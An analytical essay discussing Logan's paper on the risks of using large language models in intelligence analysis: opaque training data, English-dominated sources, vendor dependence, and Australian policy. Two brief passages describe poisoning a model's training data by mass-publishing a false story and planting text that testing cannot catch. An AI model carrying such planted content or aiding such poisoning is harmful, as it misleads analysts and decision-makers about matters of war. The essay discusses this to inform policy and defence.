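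Erskine and Miller (2026) make a stronger claim in *Computer says, “war”*, arguing that LLMs always make things up and that the result sometimes happens to match reality. This is too harsh on current systems, since developers also train models on whether their answers are right, and many models can look things up before they answer. But intelligence agencies often ask questions that have no known answer to train on, and a web search finds only what is online.

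### The paper and the project behind it

Logan's paper, "Tell me what you don't know", appeared in the *Australian Journal of International Affairs* in 2024, as one of thirteen articles in a special issue from Erskine's 2022–2025 project on AI and the resort to force. In their introduction to the issue, *AI and the Decision to Go to War*, Erskine and Miller argue that AI already has a limited and indirect influence on decisions to start wars. Intelligence analysis is one of the indirect routes. If an analyst uses an LLM to summarise the reports behind a minister's briefing, it can affect the minister's decision even if the minister never uses one.

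The researchers met at ANU in June 2023 and July 2024, and spent a day discussing their draft recommendations with government officials. The nine officials named in the final report came from the departments of Defence, Foreign Affairs, Industry and Home Affairs, and none came from the Office of National Intelligence, whose work is closest to Logan's subject.

She gave the same warning in her October 2024 seminar. Its abstract, ANU's *Tell Me What You Don’t Know* (2024), calls the two weaknesses "pathologies" and traces the added risk to the rise of private companies in data markets and changes in intelligence work after 11 September 2001. A policy brief then condensed the argument for the report Erskine prepared for the Department of Defence in 2025. Erskine also prepared an abridged version for the UN Secretary-General, after the General Assembly asked for views on military AI other than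 autonomous weapons.

### Information scarcity

Analysts have always had too little information, partly because the people they study try to hide it, a problem Logan calls information scarcity. She argues that with LLMs, this scarcity extends to the training data. Companies collect most of that data and have few commercial reasons to cooperate with intelligence agencies, so an agency can't easily get enough to build its own model. If it buys one from a vendor instead, it can't easily examine the training data to judge whether it is credible or whether an outsider has interfered with it.

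A foreign government could interfere with a model simply by publishing the same false story on several hundred websites and waiting for AI companies to collect the pages. An analyst who finds one of those pages can ask who runs the site and whether the other sites copied it, but one who gets the story from a model may have no source to trace.

Intelligence agencies have more material than they can read, but they can still face "scarcity" if they lack any account of where it came from. Dover, in *The impact of large language models on intelligence*, describes a move from scarce data to abundant data, and says the analyst's job is becoming one of finding the machine's errors. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Dover also thinks that even the most sophisticated systems are highly vulnerable to manipulation.

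### Epistemic scarcity

Logan's second point, which would hold even if companies disclosed everything, is that much of the training data comes only from online sources, where English dominates. She argues that this limits a model's ability to produce truthful judgements that could inform an ethical and accountable decision to go to war. She calls the underlying weakness epistemic scarcity, a limit on what anyone can know from the available sources.

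An invented example shows how the two weaknesses work together. Suppose an analyst in Canberra has to judge whether a small country's army would obey an order to attack its neighbour. Most people in that country get their news from local-language radio, which nobody transcribes. For weeks, callers to the stations have complained that the northern garrisons haven't been paid. The English text online consists of 300 articles, and 240 of them repeat one news agency story quoting the president's spokesman, who says the army is loyal.

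The analyst asks an LLM, which answers in confident English that the army is likely to obey. The model has no record of the radio calls, and the analyst can't tell this from the answer, a problem called epistemic scarcity. The analyst then asks the vendor what the answer is based on, but the vendor can't or won't say. Because of this second problem, information scarcity, the analyst can't see that 240 apparent confirmations are really one. The Office of National Assessments made a similar mistake in 2001, but someone could eventually trace the sources.

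### Companies did want the work

The claim about commercial incentives soon became outdated. Erskine and Miller recount that Anthropic joined the data company Palantir and Amazon Web Services in November 2024 to offer its Claude models to American defence and intelligence agencies. Meta opened its Llama models to defence and security agencies the same month, and Scale AI built a version that it advertised for planning military or intelligence operations. OpenAI partnered with the weapons company Anduril in December. The companies talked about national security and democratic values, but Erskine and Miller think they also had strong commercial motives.

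The relationship has since deepened. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes close ties between the American military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, based on records that The Intercept sued to obtain.

But companies can sell the use of a model without showing customers how they made it. A company can want a government contract and still keep its training data from competitors, or from authors who might sue over copyright. So Logan seems to have been wrong about companies' willingness to work with agencies, but her point about checking what companies supply still stands, and it matters more to an analyst.

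Cooperation can also break down. Early in 2026 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove some limits on the military's use of Claude. Anthropic refused, citing mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and in February the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. Claude was then sorting and analysing intelligence in Maven, Palantir's data platform. The Pentagon planned to remove Anthropic's products by the end of August but missed the deadline because Claude was part of so many systems, according to the Korean journalist 정 in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026). By early October it had stopped using them and had to move the work to other models, the BBC reported in *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (Prensa Libre, 2026).

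In August, a California judge called one designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). A month later, an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation, ABC News reported in *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The Pentagon meanwhile expanded its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) described early deployments of frontier models tuned for military use.

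Intelligence agencies were affected too. DiMolfetta (2026) reported that parts of the NSA lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model when the White House imposed limits (*Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). Two months later, he reported that a senior NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (*NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). In both disputes a vendor was willing to sell on some terms, but an agency that depends on one model can still lose it through a dispute unrelated to the quality of its analysis.

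Australia has less bargaining power than the Pentagon because most of the leading companies are American. In *Architectures of AI*, Hammond-Errey (2026) argues from an Australian perspective that a few technology companies now control so much data and computing power that smaller states are losing autonomy in decisions about war. She cites an estimate that Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 70% of the global cloud market. The Strategist's *Top secret cloud and AI loomerism* describes a top-secret cloud from Amazon Web Services as the foundation for the planned use of AI in Australia's intelligence and defence agencies.

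### Would running its own model help an agency?

An agency no longer has to train a model from scratch to control one. Some developers publish their models' weights, and the best of these models now perform nearly as well as the leading closed ones. An agency can download the weights, run the model on a secure network, adapt it with classified material and keep it for as long as it likes. No vendor can switch it off or see the agency's questions. This removes much of the practical difficulty Logan described in 2024.

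Access to the weights helps much less with checking the model, because nobody can fully recover the training documents from them. An agency can test the model on thousands of questions and still not know whether someone planted text that affects the answer to an untested one. To find out, it would need the training data, which developers often keep private even when they publish the weights.

*Mind the Gap* (2024) warns that the personal data in commercial models can end up being used for military surveillance and targeting, including by adversaries, and suggests that armed forces may need to keep their systems separate from such models. An agency that took this advice would face Logan's first problem, finding enough data to train its own model.

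### Other languages and an agency's own files

Logan's premise about English was right for early models. OpenAI reported that about 93% of the words in the training data for GPT-3, its 2020 model, were English. Developers have since added much more text in other languages, and newer models have narrowed the gap in test scores between English and other languages. They still tend to do worse in languages with little text online.

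Those scores need to be read with care. One common test, which OpenAI published in 2024, uses an existing set of exam questions that professional translators put from English into 14 languages, including Swahili and Yoruba. A good score in Yoruba shows that a model can understand the question and knows the answer, but not that it knows what Yoruba speakers are saying about their government. Logan is concerned about the second kind of knowledge, and a model's fluency in a language can hide that it lacks this knowledge.

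A more direct remedy is to give the model an agency's own documents. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of files for passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model with the question. In the hypothetical case, an embassy cable about the unpaid soldiers would probably change the answer, and the analyst could open the cable and see who wrote it.

Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* describes large language models as exceptionally good at giving quick overviews of long documents, and says they may become essential to analysts who combine all kinds of sources. But it also raises the research question of how anyone could verify that the models' summaries meet American intelligence standards, which require objectivity, political independence and claims that a reader can trace to their sources.

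This method is probably the best answer to Logan's argument, because the model's training data matters less when the facts come from files of known origin. But it depends on someone collecting the right files. If no one recorded the radio calls, there is nothing to retrieve. The model also interprets the documents through patterns from its training, so it may misread a local insult as a threat.

### What analysts stand to gain

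The case for using large language models in intelligence analysis starts with how much analysts have to read. *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), by the American think tank SCSP and the Australian think tank ASPI, says that generative AI has shown the potential to revolutionise intelligence work. It looks for uses at each stage of an analyst's work, which is more modest than asking a model for a final judgement on war.

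In her brief for Erskine's report, the philosopher Karina Vold makes a related case about systems that only partly automate a task, such as translators and chatbots. These systems can support people's memory, attention, search and comprehension, and she thinks decision-makers who use them well could gain critical strategic advantages.

Translation is a particularly good argument against Logan's warning. Agencies' human staff have language gaps too, and an office with two speakers of a language can't follow fifty local radio stations. Software that transcribes and translates the broadcasts might reduce epistemic scarcity, even if its model learned mostly from English. An LLM with known flaws may still improve on what the office could do before, which is the fair comparison.

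Agencies may also have little choice about using large language models. The Strategist's *AI is revolutionising journalism. Intelligence is next* asks what will happen when ministers and officials who get personalised AI summaries everywhere else start to expect them from Australian intelligence agencies, which still mostly deliver fixed, one-way reports.

Vold is partly optimistic, but she warns that people may lose skills they hand over to such tools. She also warns that a tool can become so much a part of people's thinking that its change or failure affects how well they think. The Pentagon's removal of Claude is the kind of event she warned about.

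Her concern is about the analyst, while Logan's is mainly about the data, and the two problems add up. Earlier technology mostly gave analysts more material and processed it faster, leaving them to form hypotheses and argue over what the evidence meant. An LLM can also propose the hypotheses and draft the argument. An analyst who starts from such a draft gets less practice in building a case from raw reports, and so is less likely to notice that the draft leaves out the northern garrisons.

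### Do authoritarian states have an advantage?

Logan concludes that Western states such as Australia are at an operational disadvantage because authoritarian states can harvest online data with greater legal compliance from private companies. An Australian agency has to buy the data, negotiate for it or go without.

Logan's own work on mass surveillance gives reason to doubt that this difference in legal power produces better analysis. A government that censors its internet loses some of the information it most wants, because people who expect officials to read their posts are careful about what they write. A model trained on that text could be a very poor guide to public anger.

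Western agencies can also get data without compelling anyone to hand it over. Just Security describes how the American government gets vast amounts of information about Americans from commercial sources, and warns that LLMs make it faster to analyse whole populations and infer people's beliefs and associations. This weakens Logan's claim of a disadvantage, at least for the United States. It also shows that some of the limits on Western agencies protect their own citizens, so a government shouldn't treat every limit as a handicap to remove.

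### Her recommendations and Australian policy

Logan makes five recommendations to the Australian government in Erskine's report:

- Decide whether defence and intelligence agencies should buy LLMs, develop them or do both, and use that decision to limit the models' weaknesses in autonomous decision-making.
- Adopt common procurement guidelines and oversight for generative AI tools across the sector, wherever they feed into decisions.
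- Regulate data markets, and Australia's access to them, through its alliances.
- Include the national security sector in the government's wider discussions of AI safety, without giving it wholesale exceptions.
- Encourage agencies to discuss the accuracy of AI tools together, including the limits of language and sourcing, perhaps with a shared place to test products before buying them.

The procurement recommendation would be stronger with a specific demand. In the same report, the law professor Ashley Deeks proposes contracts that give the Department of Defence good visibility into a system's data sets, training and limitations, which would directly address information scarcity. A vendor may refuse a customer as small as Australia, which is a reason to make the demand with allies, as Logan suggests for data markets.

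Logan argues that national security officials should join the AI safety discussions because they would learn something from the debate. She accepts that the final guidelines may not apply to their agencies. Australia's federal policy on responsible use of AI in government, which took effect in September 2024, excludes the Defence portfolio and the intelligence agencies but allows them to adopt parts of it voluntarily. An update in December 2025 kept that arrangement. The government also announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2025 to test advanced systems, which could give the agencies a place to join the discussions without accepting the same rules as everyone else.

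Logan cites a report by the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, the independent watchdog for Australia's intelligence agencies. It found that many agencies had been active in setting up AI governance boards and were aware of bias in training data. She thinks ethical use should also mean "well-informed, sceptical use". A board can approve a tool that treats people fairly and complies with the law but gives the wrong answer about whether an army will fight.
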